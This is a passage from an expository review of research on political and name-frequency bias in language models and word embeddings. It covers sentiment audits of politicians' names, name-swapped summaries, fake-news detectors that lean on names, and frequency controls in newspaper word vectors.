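The researchers then had each model complete sentences such as "Donald is a" 50 times, and used a separate program to score how negative the results were. GPT-2's texts about a Donald averaged 0.546, against 0.331 for all names, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. "Barack" scored 0.509 and "Hillary" 0.490, so the high scores were not limited to one party. News about leading politicians is often critical, which could account for all three scores. But "Alice" scored 0.620, so names not associated with a prominent politician can also produce negative text.

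Such associations can affect other tasks. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short reading-comprehension exercises, each involving two people, and swapped the names. In one question-answering model, swapping the names changed 9.8 per cent of the answers overall and 34.6 per cent when one of the names was Hillary. In a version trained on a different set of exercises, it changed only 2.5 per cent overall, perhaps because many of the names in those exercises did not refer to any particular person.

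### Sentiment towards hundreds of politicians

Later studies replaced open-ended completions with fixed tasks and used far more names. The 2025 study inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European newspapers and asked seven language models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the person named. It measured inconsistency by the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if all 1,319 versions of a sentence get the same label and 1 bit if half are labelled positive and half neutral.

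The researchers checked by hand that the sentences would fit other names, and made a male and a female version of each. They rejected one in which Angela Merkel was about to discuss a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, since a foreign politician could not do that. But they accepted one in which José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the president of Uzbekistan would damage the European Union's reputation, reasoning that anyone can hold a meeting, although a meeting held by a Canadian opposition leader would hardly have that effect. They also accepted one about a recommendation that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties", which makes little sense with the name of a living politician. Poor fit adds variation to the results, but it would create a gap between left and right only if the sentences fitted one side better than the other.

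Every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, the models gave more positive labels to left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative labels to right-wing and far-right ones. The gap was wider in larger models, and wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Adolf Hitler had the lowest score, −0.81. Human readers would probably also find a neutral sentence darker if it were about Hitler than if it were about someone else, so part of the measured bias is knowledge of what people did.

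As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues gave each politician an invented name that matched their gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, most of the gap between left and right disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly. The models therefore responded mainly to what they had learned about the real people. A small difference between women's names (+0.03) and men's (−0.01) remained, and Russian and other non-Western names still scored lower. An invented name removes a person's fame, party and record together, so the control cannot show which of them mattered or how many mentions it takes for a name to affect a model's output.

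In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tried to solve the problem of fit by having GPT-5.1 write roughly 1,000 sentences for each of four political tasks: sentiment, leadership, policy intent and misconduct. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, balanced across the political spectrum and limited in number per country, and tested 16 openly available models released between late 2023 and April 2025. Results on the generated sentences correlated with those on real news sentences at between 0.70 and 0.98, depending on the model and language.

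The score takes two steps to calculate. Suppose a sentence reveals that X had undisclosed business ties. The possible labels are "minor lapse" (worth 3), "conflict of interest" (2) and "requires investigation" (1). If a model gives these labels probabilities of 20, 70 and 10 per cent for one name, the raw value is 0.6 + 1.4 + 0.1 = 2.1. If the average for all 984 names is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, this politician scores +1 on that sentence. The researchers then average these scores over sentences and tasks.

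As with the WEAT effect size, a score can be large even if the names barely change the probabilities. The example also shows how hard it is to write a sentence with one right answer, because undisclosed business ties are a conflict of interest that might well require investigation.

Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians averaged +0.040, and right-wing and far-right ones −0.052. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. These two results overlap because the researchers could not balance the list by gender. Women made up 23.5 per cent of the left-wing to centrist group and 12.6 per cent of the right-wing and far-right one. If the gender gap is the same in both groups, the difference in the share of women explains about one ninth of the gap between the political groups (0.010 of 0.092).

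It is harder to tell whether that source is party or individual conduct. Jacinda Ardern had one of the highest scores (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87), but the far right as a whole scored slightly above the other groups on leadership. Alexei Navalny, at +0.50, is known around the world more for opposing Vladimir Putin and being imprisoned than for his place on the left–right spectrum.

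Elbouanani and colleagues also measured how often the models chose the intended label. Trump, Navalny, Ardern, Hillary Clinton, Ursula von der Leyen and Nicolás Maduro each ranked in the least accurate quarter of names in more than 45 per cent of the combinations tested, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. All six are famous, and some have positive scores while others have negative ones, which would fit the idea that a model's strong associations with a name override the text. But the study related accuracy to bias, not to how often each politician is mentioned. The losses were also small. Navalny's average F1 score was only 0.03 below the others', and replacing every name with "X" did not significantly improve accuracy.

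### A few labelled texts can be enough

Large models learn about politicians from billions of words, which makes it hard to trace an association to its source. Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), working in Poland, had a smaller model and its complete set of labelled texts. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* describes their audit of this model, which scores the emotional tone of Polish text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). They had built it by further training an existing language model on social media posts that 20 psychology students had rated.

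When given only the names of 24 well-known politicians, the program returned scores from 42.3 to 56.6. Party and gender together explained about two thirds of the variation. Politicians from the governing right-wing coalition scored lowest, and those from the largest opposition group scored 5.8 points higher on average. The gender result is weak evidence because the sample included only two women. Public trust in each politician explained far less of the variation than party did, which suggests that the scores did not simply reflect the politicians' general popularity.

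The researchers found 459 posts that named any of the 24 politicians, under 6 per cent of the training set. The most-mentioned politician appeared in 71 of them and the median one in 8.5. When the researchers deleted these posts and retrained the program, the gap between the government and the largest opposition group fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. The deleted posts therefore accounted for most of the bias, even though a typical politician appeared in fewer than ten. The rest may come from the original language model or from posts that the search misclassified, such as those about Lech Kaczyński, the late twin brother of the governing party's leader.

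Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the bias to the annotators' own politics. They rule out the tone of the posts because the average rating of the posts about each politician did not explain the program's scores. This argument is weak because an average rating reflects both what the posts said and how the annotators felt about them, so the result counts as much against annotator bias as against hostile text. The regression may also have been too small to detect either, since it covered 22 politicians, most of them with only a handful of posts. The annotators gave strongly progressive answers on gay rights in a short questionnaire, yet the program scored the far-right opposition about as high as the rest of the opposition. If the annotators were the source of the bias, they were probably expressing dislike of the government more than support for the left.

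### Exchanging Trump and Biden

Summaries can be used to test how much importance a model gives to a politician. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) took 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They swapped the names, had four models summarise both versions of each article, and compared the summaries. To check the results, they also substituted Barack Obama and George W. Bush.

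Three of the programs wrote their own sentences instead of copying them from the article. Their summaries used Trump's name less often than they used Biden's when the same article named Biden instead. Trump had more articles in the sample, so greater prominence in the news did not lead to more mentions in the summaries. The three programs also used the word "administration" less with Trump's name, as if he acted alone more than other presidents. The published tables give the direction and statistical significance of these differences but not their size, and with this many articles even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

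Most of the programs used "Vice President" more with Biden's name, even for articles from 2021, when he was president. The three programs that write their own sentences were trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 2007 to 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of those years. The programs had learned an outdated fact, which is a different problem from political preference.

The summaries changed most when the article focused on the person whose name was replaced. Prominence within an article therefore has its own effect, but these articles also fit the other name least. Words such as "impeachment" and "Republican" were typical of the Trump articles whose summaries changed most. An article about Trump's impeachment becomes false when it names Biden instead, and the researchers did not remove such articles.

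The summaries also contained names that were in neither version of the article. In a clear case of amplification, one program attributed part of a report on immigration to the columnist Ruben Navarrette, whom the report never mentioned. He wrote for CNN, so his name probably appeared often in the program's training data.

Zhou and Tan chose Trump and Biden because 62.9 per cent of the articles that mentioned any American politician mentioned at least one of them. They therefore compared very prominent politicians with one another, and their results do not show how a summary would treat a backbencher.

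### When a name stands in for the content

The clearest case of a model learning a name instead of the content comes from fake-news detection. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) examined true and fake news items from the Chinese social network Weibo. Among items that named Donald Trump, 3 per cent were fake between 2010 and 2017, compared with 67 per cent in 2018. A detector trained on the earlier items can lower its error by treating Trump's name as a sign of truth, but it will then misclassify most of the 2018 items that name him.

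The earlier figure comes from only 29 items, one of them fake, and the later one from 144. Among items naming the footballer Lionel Messi, the share of fakes rose from none of 8 to 89 per cent of 95. With as few as 8 items, a name can seem to predict the label perfectly by chance. The share can also change for more common names, as it did for Beijing, where it fell from 51 per cent of 543 items to 32 per cent of 197. The percentages don't show whether the people named are honest, because a fake story about Trump, for example, is usually somebody else's invention.

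Zhu and colleagues corrected the problem by training two models together, an ordinary detector that processes the whole item and a second model that processes only the names in it. During training, the prediction combined 80 per cent of the detector's score with 20 per cent of the names-only score. After training, the researchers discarded the names-only model and used only the detector. The names-only model was meant to capture whatever the names predict, so that the detector would learn from style, emotion and content. The researchers also deleted or masked some words and names at random during training so that the detector could not depend on them.

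The first part of this method does not guarantee that the detector will avoid the shortcut of relying on names. Suppose the only useful information in an item is Trump's name, and the names-only model learns a score of about −3.5, the log odds for a 3 per cent chance of being fake. The combined score is 0.8 times the detector's score plus 0.2 times the names-only score. It should also be −3.5, so the detector's score must be −3.5 too. With unlimited training, the detector would therefore learn the same shortcut as before. The method can help only because real training stops early and real items contain other clues.

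The gains were modest. The researchers trained five detectors on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. On the Weibo data, the correction raised the F1 score, averaged over real and fake items, from 0.760 to 0.771 for a detector built on the language model BERT. The largest gain for any detector was from 0.705 to 0.731. Gains were mostly smaller on a collection of English celebrity news, whose items are about five times as long and offer more clues besides names. In a test on 31,751 items collected by a working system in 2021, the F1 score for fake items rose by 1.1 to 6.5 per cent of its previous value. One detector became slightly less accurate overall.

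### What these studies counted

All six studies count mentions in some way, but few count them in the text the model was trained on, and none uses the counts to explain its results.

| | What the researchers counted | How they used the count |
|---|---|---|
| Shwartz and colleagues | Mentions in American media, not in GPT-2's training text | To choose famous people |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2025 | Mentions in CC-News, a large news collection | To choose politicians |
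| Elbouanani and colleagues, 2026 | Mentions in CC-News | To choose politicians |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | Labelled training posts naming each politician | To weight politicians in the analysis |
| Zhou and Tan | Test articles naming Trump or Biden | To justify choosing those two |
| Zhu and colleagues | Labelled items naming each person, company or place | To show that labels changed over time |

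The mathematics of word vectors suggests that how often a politician is mentioned should affect the size of their score more than its direction, because a model learns a reputation more reliably from more text. The evidence is compatible with this, since fictional names have little effect and the most extreme scores belong to people known around the world. But both of the large sentiment studies picked the most-mentioned politicians in each country and political group, so obscure ones are mostly missing. The 2026 study already has mention counts and scores for 984 people, and comparing the two within each party and gender would be an easy first test.

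### Rarely mentioned names

The best evidence on names at the other end of the scale concerns countries. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They counted country names in Wikipedia and a collection of books to estimate how often BERT's training text mentioned each country, so the study is a direct test of frequency.

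The first effect occurs when text is split into pieces, before the model processes any meaning. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 items, and any word outside it is broken into fragments, so "Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra". Country names that stayed whole averaged about 75,000 mentions, while those split into four or more pieces averaged about 4,300. Frequency explained 38 per cent of the variation in the number of pieces, even though multi-word names such as "United States" always count as more than one piece.

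Splitting a name into fragments changes the position of its vector. Researchers often represent a split word by the average of its fragments, which makes the vector shorter and moves it towards the centre of the space. Split country names were therefore more similar to one another than whole ones, but less similar when the researchers used only the first fragment. An analyst who compares politicians should check whether any surnames are split, since the method of combining the fragments can reverse the result.

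Rare names were also less distinct when the software kept them whole. The average cosine similarity was 0.610 among the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 0.582 among the most-mentioned tenth. Haiti had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, and France with 21. Frequency explained 8 per cent of the variation in similarity, and 9 per cent when the researchers put all the names into identical sentences. Differences in the test sentences therefore cannot explain the effect, although it is small.

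Frequency is also difficult to separate from wealth. Mentions correlated at 0.82 with a country's gross domestic product, and rich and poor countries differ in both how often people write about them and what they write.

The clearest practical difference was in how accurately BERT filled in country names hidden from Wikipedia sentences. It was right 42 per cent of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26 per cent for rarely mentioned ones. Each of the 134 countries was the correct answer equally often, so any ten should have received 7.5 per cent of the guesses. The ten most-guessed countries received 25 per cent and the ten least-guessed 2 per cent. This skew does not necessarily mean that BERT amplified an imbalance in its training text, because the ten most-guessed countries may have had an even larger share of that text.

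Training on more text did not solve the problem. A version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in over a hundred languages had a similar gap. Training the model further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 chosen countries raised its accuracy on those countries by 13 per cent but lowered it on the others by 3 per cent.

*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that rare words were easier to identify from their vectors than common ones. BERT gives a word a new vector in every sentence, so each word has a cloud of vectors. A simple classifier that had to recognise a word among 1,000 random ones failed 3 per cent of the time for rare words and 40 per cent for the most common. Common words have wider clouds, partly because they have more meanings, and wide clouds are harder to tell apart. This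 result is compatible with the findings above, because a rare country name can have a compact cloud that is easy to distinguish from that of an unrelated word such as "bicycle" but lies very close to the clouds of other rare country names.

In BERT, common names tend to be less similar to one another than rare names are, but in the shuffled-text experiments with skip-gram and GloVe, common words clustered together. So a frequency correction that works for one kind of embedding could make another worse.

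None of these studies tested politicians' names. If the pattern carries over, a model would represent a president in detail and a backbencher more vaguely, with a vector similar to those of many colleagues. Some surnames, unlike most country names, are also common words, so a model learns the name of a rarely mentioned politician called Brown mainly from text about other things.

### Finding documents about obscure people

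Many chatbots and search tools look up documents before they answer. They turn the question and every document into vectors and retrieve the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. If the vectors of obscure people are less distinct, the search may miss articles about them that are in the archive.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such searches miss something relevant. They sampled people, places and things that have English Wikipedia pages, and used the page of a related item as the query. For example, a query about Romanesque architecture should find a particular Romanesque church. A search succeeded if it ranked the right page in the top 50 of 800 pages. The other 799 had no direct link to the query. Random ranking would succeed 6 per cent of the time. Contriever, a widely used retrieval model, succeeded about 11 per cent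 of the time, though other models did considerably better.

A simple program could predict an item's success rate from its vector alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78 for the eight retrieval models tested. Some regions of the vector space are therefore hard to reach from almost any query.

This does not show that those regions contain the rarely mentioned people. The success rate measures how easily a search finds an item, not how often it appears in the training text, and a well-known church could be as hard to find as an obscure one. The results for country names make a link with rarity plausible, but testing it would require mention counts for the same items.

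Taghavi and colleagues also tried a remedy. They flagged the names in each document that their program predicted would be hard to find, and added a version of the document with background text about them. In one test with three subject areas, this raised the ranking score of the retrieval model BGE-M3 from 10.4 to 13.9 out of 100, while adding background on randomly chosen names raised it only to 11.5. The background text came from Wikipedia, so the method can't provide any for a protest organiser without a Wikipedia page.

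## Studies that use newspaper word vectors as evidence about politics

Social scientists train word vectors on newspapers to work out who held an office, which politicians the press associates with the left, or how two outlets differ. Their findings can depend on portrayal (the words journalists put around a name) or on prominence (how often the name appears). Both affect cosine similarity, so a result that seems to reflect portrayal may come from mention counts alone.

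### Presidents and mayors in the *New York Times*

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Word Embeddings for Evolving Semantic Discovery*, used 99,872 *New York Times* articles published between January 1990 and July 2016. They gave each word a separate vector for each of the 27 years. To find the holders of an office, they took the vector of a known holder in one year and searched the other years for the closest word. Starting from "obama" in 2016, the search found the right president in every year, allowing for election years. Starting from "blasio" in 2015, it found the mayor of New York City in every year except 2006, when it returned no relevant name, and 2011, when it returned "cuomo", the governor of New York State.

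This search works only if all the years share one system of coordinates. Training determines the angles between vectors but not their directions. Suppose a model trained on 2015 places the president at (4, 3) and the depot protest at (5, 12), with a cosine of 0.86. A model trained on 2016 might place both a quarter turn away, at (−3, 4) and (−12, 5), with the same cosine. But the cosine between the president's two vectors is 0, so an analyst who compared them directly would conclude that coverage of the president had changed completely.

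The usual remedy is to train each year separately and then rotate the vectors to bring the shared words as close together as possible. Yao and colleagues instead fit all the years at once, minimising the error in reproducing each year's table of PMI values plus a penalty on the distance between a word's vectors in consecutive years. Needlessly rotating one year's vectors would move every word and make the penalty large, so the years stay aligned. The penalty's weight controls how closely the years are tied together, from no alignment at zero to the same vector for each word in every year at infinity.

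If the newspaper doesn't mention a name for a year, the penalty also makes the model place that name near its positions in the years before and after. When the researchers kept only 0.1 per cent of the data for every third year, the share of correct first answers on a larger test rose slightly, from 33.1 to 35.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues present this as a strength, and for sparse archives it is. But a vector labelled 1997 may depend almost entirely on articles from other years, so the method is poorly suited to dating a sudden change in how a newspaper treats someone.

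That larger test had 11,028 questions about roles such as British prime minister and Super Bowl champion. The first answer from an ordinary word2vec model, which has one vector per word for the whole period, was right 26.6 per cent of the time. In such a model, the closest match to a name is always the name itself, so this is the score for assuming that every role stayed with the same person or team. The near-perfect results for presidents and mayors are therefore far from typical.

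Yao and colleagues credit those results partly to titles, since reporters write "President Obama" and "Mayor de Blasio". Tennis players have no such titles, and starting from "nadal" in 2010, the search found the year-end men's number one in only 14 of the other 25 years. Some of the wrong answers were players better known to American readers. For 2000 it returned Pete Sampras instead of the Brazilian Gustavo Kuerten, and for 2002 it returned Jennifer Capriati, who played women's tennis.

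The search for office-holders measures portrayal only in the narrow sense of the role that reporters attach to a name. Yao and colleagues measure prominence separately, by the length of the vector. Wilson and Schakel also found in an experiment that this length rises with frequency. The lengths for presidents' names rise and fall with their terms in office. However, the model has only one vector a year for each surname, so the length for "clinton" stays high while Hillary Clinton is secretary of state.

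The method does not work for obscure politicians. Yao and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than 200 times in the whole corpus, so a legislator the newspaper named seven times a year would have no vector. They chose New York's mayor because the *Times* discusses that city more than any other. A search for the mayors of a small town would probably fail, and a member of New York's city council might not be in the vocabulary.

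### A liberal–conservative line

Kozlowski and colleagues tried to measure something closer to political reputation, using word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of American news from Google News. To build a political line, they subtracted the vector for "conservative" from the vector for "liberal", did the same with four similar pairs, and averaged the results. A word's position on the line is its cosine with this average. "Prius" and "latte" fell on the liberal side, and "pickup" and "Texas" fell on the conservative side.

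Kozlowski and colleagues then placed American presidents, vice presidents and presidential candidates on the line. All fell on their own party's side except Jimmy Carter, whose position they connect with his religious conservatism. This explanation is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. Each politician's position also averages the vectors for their full name and surname, and "Carter" is a common surname.

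Three of the five pairs consist of party names, such as "Democrats" and "Republicans". Reporters often print a politician's party next to the name, so the line may mainly recover party labels, which a simple word count would also reveal. Checking whether the line ranks politicians correctly within a party would be a better test of ideology. Kozlowski and colleagues checked their lines for gender, race and class against a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 words, and found correlations of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.52. The political line has no such check. Everyone on it is also extremely famous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a backbencher.

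### Comparing news outlets

Vectors trained separately on two outlets could show whether the outlets use the same words differently. In *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) trained word2vec on 101,000 articles from the left-wing HuffPost and 81,000 from the right-wing Breitbart News. They fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other and measured how close each word's mapped vector was to the same word's vector in the other set. They expected the two vectors to be further apart for politically loaded words than for neutral ones.

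The data did not support this. The median similarity was 0.60 for loaded words the researchers chose by hand and 0.56 for the whole shared vocabulary. A few words, including "immigration", "welfare" and "abortion", had noticeably different neighbours in the two outlets. Spinde and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak result, including too little text. The Breitbart vectors solved 38 per cent of a standard set of analogies, compared with 50 per cent for the HuffPost vectors.

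Names made up 387 of the 1,000 words that differed most between the two outlets. The outlets may well portray people differently, but names could also differ because many are rare and because the same surname can refer to different people in each outlet. When the researchers compared each word with others of similar frequency, only 126 new words entered the top 1,000, so rarity does not explain most of the list. They did not separate politicians from other people.

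Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, examined whether the embedding method was at fault. They collected 520,798 articles that 47 American outlets published between 2010 and 2021, and grouped them by the outlet's political rating. They ran WEAT on each group to measure bias against women, African Americans and Muslims. They expected conservative outlets to score higher on all three, based on research in psychology.

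They compared word2vec with three alternatives. The first, a frequency-agnostic method, trains the vectors against a second program built to distinguish rare words from common ones, so that the vectors lose information about frequency. The second trains BERT further on the articles and then gives it single words on their own. The third averages BERT's vectors for a word across all the sentences where it occurs.

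| Method | Correlation with human ratings of word similarity | Gender: conservative minus liberal | Ethnicity: conservative minus liberal | Religion: conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | −0.03 to 0.07 | +0.38 | +0.04 | −0.60 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.46 to 0.57 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| BERT, trained further | 0.25 to 0.48 | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.43 |
| BERT, averaged over sentences | 0.62 to 0.77 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

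The choice of method often mattered more than the outlet's politics. On religion, the same liberal articles scored 0.30 with word2vec and 1.17 with the frequency-agnostic method. Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that the frequency-agnostic and averaged vectors represent bias more accurately than word2vec, though not consistently for every type of bias. They advise against reading much into the exact value of a WEAT score.

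The researchers' ranking of the methods is open to doubt because they treated a larger gap between liberal and conservative outlets, in the expected direction, as more accurate. Nobody knows how large the real gap is, so this standard would favour a method that exaggerates it. The averaged vectors, which agreed best with human ratings, showed almost no gap. Either the outlets barely differ on these tests, or what BERT learned in its original training hides the difference.

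The word2vec result is also suspicious. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that its near-zero correlation with human ratings came from a shortage of text. But the HuffPost vectors, trained on about a third as many articles as this study's liberal group, scored 0.65 and 0.71 on the same two similarity tests. A fault in the training or the settings seems more likely, so the study is weak evidence against word2vec. It better supports the idea that researchers should test their vectors on ordinary words before using them to measure bias.

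### When name frequency explains the result

Kozlowski and colleagues argued that "it makes little difference if a word is talked about more or less", because only a change in its context should move its vector. The strongest evidence against this is in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), which used tweets instead of news.

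The researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Many areas had too few tweets to produce good vectors, so they trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets from all areas, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. A WEAT score for each area measured how much closer white names were to pleasant words than Black names were. The researchers compared these scores with five other measures, including implicit bias, measured by a reaction-time test, and explicit bias, measured by how warmly people say they feel towards each group.

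| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of name mentions | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

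The figures are standardised regression coefficients, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant. Without controls, areas with higher WEAT scores had more implicit and explicit bias, so the tweets seemed to reflect local prejudice. The association held under standard controls for poverty, population, education, rural households and region. But when van Loon and colleagues controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, none of the five coefficients remained significant.

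The negative signs were an early reason for concern, because a measure of prejudice should not be higher where racial resentment is lower. One possible reason is that the two bias measures average the scores of everyone who took the test, while the survey measures cover only white respondents. A larger Black population could therefore lower an area's average bias without changing what its white residents think.

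Van Loon and colleagues attribute the result to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. A rare name therefore ends up nearer to unpleasant words, whatever is written about the people who have it. Black names are rarest where few Black Americans live, so those areas get the highest WEAT scores. Anything else that varies with the size of the Black population will then correlate with the scores.

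Suppose, as an invented example, that the WEAT score has a correlation of −0.5 with the frequency of Black names, and that this frequency has a correlation of −0.4 with implicit bias. Even if the score contains no other relevant information, its correlation with implicit bias will be −0.5 × −0.4 = 0.20. If the observed correlation is 0.23, a regression that includes name frequency gives the score a coefficient of (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.5²), or 0.04.

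The same could happen with political parties. Large parties get more newspaper mentions and more votes, so a researcher who compared the pleasantness of each party's vector with its poll rating could find a strong correlation even if the newspaper described every party in the same terms.

The evidence does not quite support the claim that name frequency explains every correlation. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 and significant with the standard controls. With name frequency as a control, it is still −0.12 but no longer significant, because the estimate is less precise. Name frequency could also be partly a result of prejudice, if people in hostile areas avoid mentioning Black residents. Controlling for it would then remove some of what the researcher wants to measure. Still, the experiments with shuffled text, which doesn't portray anyone, independently confirm that frequency alone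 can make word vectors more similar.

### Controls for frequency and sampling error

Van Loon and colleagues recommend adding name frequency to the regression or using embeddings designed to be unaffected by it. Researchers who have the corpus can also equalise the counts. For example, if a newspaper mentions the president 10,000 times and a backbencher 100 times, they can keep 100 random mentions of the president, replace the name with a placeholder in the rest, and retrain the model. They then repeat this with many random samples. If the backbencher's score falls within the range of the president's scores, the newspaper may portray both alike. This comparison is fair but has limited statistical power, because vectors based on 100 mentions vary so much.

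Sampling error also makes vectors look further apart than they are, as Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) show in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*. In their example, the estimated vector for "immigration" is (−0.1, 1.2) among Democrats, and the Republicans' true vector is (0, 1). The squared distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the Democrats' true vector were also (0, 1), the true distance would be zero, and any error in the estimate would increase it. On average, the squared distance is too large by the sum of the squared standard errors, so subtracting that sum corrects the estimate. If both standard errors were 0.15, the estimate would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. The correction also removes most of the error from cosine similarity.

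The error is larger when the groups are unequal in size. If 1,000 mentions divide equally between two groups, the error is proportional to 1/500 + 1/500, or 0.004. If they divide 900 to 100, it is proportional to 1/900 + 1/100, or 0.011, nearly three times as much. Green and colleagues confirmed this by assigning tweets that contain the word "children" to random groups, so the true distance between the groups was zero. The unequal groups looked further apart than the equal ones at every sample size. More text reduced both errors but left the ratio between them about the same.

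An obscure politician can therefore seem to divide the press more than a famous one. Suppose two newspapers agree in how they portray the president and in how they portray a minor-party member, but both mention the minor-party member far less. Unless a study corrects for this difference in mentions, the distance between the newspapers' vectors will be larger for the minor-party member.

Association tests can also hide how little data they use. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that these tests average each word's similarities before comparing the groups, which discards information about sample size and variation. In the paper's simulations, random numbers with the same underlying mean produced seemingly large effect sizes.

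Robinette, Barsky and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent use of a frequency control in *Frankly Speaking*, a study of politicians' own writing. They trained one word2vec model for each party and year on 10,420 email newsletters from members of Congress, then measured the distance between the parties' vectors for 16 election terms. They compared each term's distance with the distances for the 100 shared words closest to it in frequency. In most cases, the parties' vectors for the election term were no further apart than their vectors for these ordinary words. "Certification" was an exception. Its distance rose from the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three.

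Robinette and colleagues also split each party's newsletters into random halves, trained a model on each half and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each term. They treat the overlap between the parties as low only if it is below the overlap between two halves of the same party's newsletters. A similar test on random halves of HuffPost's own articles would have shown how much of its distance from Breitbart came from sampling error. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) uses a simpler check, which trains a model five times on the same text and compares each word's 20 nearest neighbours. This check measures the randomness of training but not the effect of which articles happen to be in the corpus.

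The newsletter models had only about 326 documents each on average, so real differences in meaning could easily be smaller than the sampling error. The neighbouring words still suggest some differences. By 2024, Democrats used "integrity" with words about access to voting, while Republicans used it with words about citizenship checks and border security. The study did not test politicians' names, but its method would suit them. An analyst could compare the distance between two newspapers' vectors for a politician with the distances for 100 other people whom the newspapers mention equally often. Other names would be a better comparison than ordinary words because many names were among the most distant words in the HuffPost and Breitbart study.

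### Vectors from language models

Language models can produce a vector for any name, however rare, because they build unfamiliar names from fragments, but the vector may contain little information about the person. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, whose 2026 audit swapped politicians' names in generated sentences, also compared the politicians' vectors. The vectors of some Japanese, Hong Kong, Ukrainian and Russian politicians clustered by nationality, with different political alignments mixed together. The researchers suggest that when a model has little specific information about someone, the vector depends on patterns associated with the parts of the name. An analyst who tried to infer an obscure politician's ideology from such a vector might be measuring nationality instead.

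Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan line inside the openly available language model Llama 3.1, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Subtracting the average vector for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican tweets gave a line much like the one in the Google News vectors. A random Republican tweet scored higher on it than a random Democratic one 71.5 per cent of the time. Training a line to separate the parties raised this to 94.5 per cent, so simple averages can miss much of the political information in a model. These figures reflect how politicians write rather than how the press portrays them.

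Television captions offer more direct evidence about the media. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026) trained BERT further on captions from CNN and Fox News segments that showed a single congresswoman on screen, then had it complete the sentence "Women are ...". The study compared each word's probability with that in a baseline model trained on Google News. "Terrified" and "forgotten" were near the top of the list for both networks. The study reports percentage increases, which can make unlikely words look important. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is a 900 per cent increase, but the word is still very unlikely. The captions may also include the congresswoman's own words, so "terrified" could come from her argument about other women rather than the network's portrayal of her.

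## Whether minority viewpoints survive classification and summary

News usually reports an opinion through somebody who holds it. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) describes a common way to break an opinion into a topic, a holder, a claim and sometimes a sentiment. A view that only obscure people hold therefore tends to appear in the news as rarely as they do. In the invented newspaper, the case for keeping the bus depot open appears only where the protest organiser does. According to the indexing hypothesis, reporters also give little space to views that no powerful official shares.

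A politician's prominence also does not show how common their views are. Daffara and colleagues distinguish ideology, a stable system of ideas that a group shares, from stance, a position on a particular target that varies between individuals. A president who breaks with the governing party over one policy can bring wide coverage to a rare view, while a backbencher who repeats the party line adds a rarely heard voice but no new view. Counting names therefore cannot measure the coverage of viewpoints, which requires a person or program to classify what people said.

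### Classifying opinions about immigration

Fadda, Motta and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints*, tested such a program on news about immigration to the United Kingdom from the summer of 2023. They used a language model to extract statements and their speakers' names, and selected 402 statements by 52 speakers. Another model proposed a list of viewpoints, which experts revised. The experts had to add one of the final nine viewpoints, in which immigration is a practical matter to manage, with no stance for or against it.

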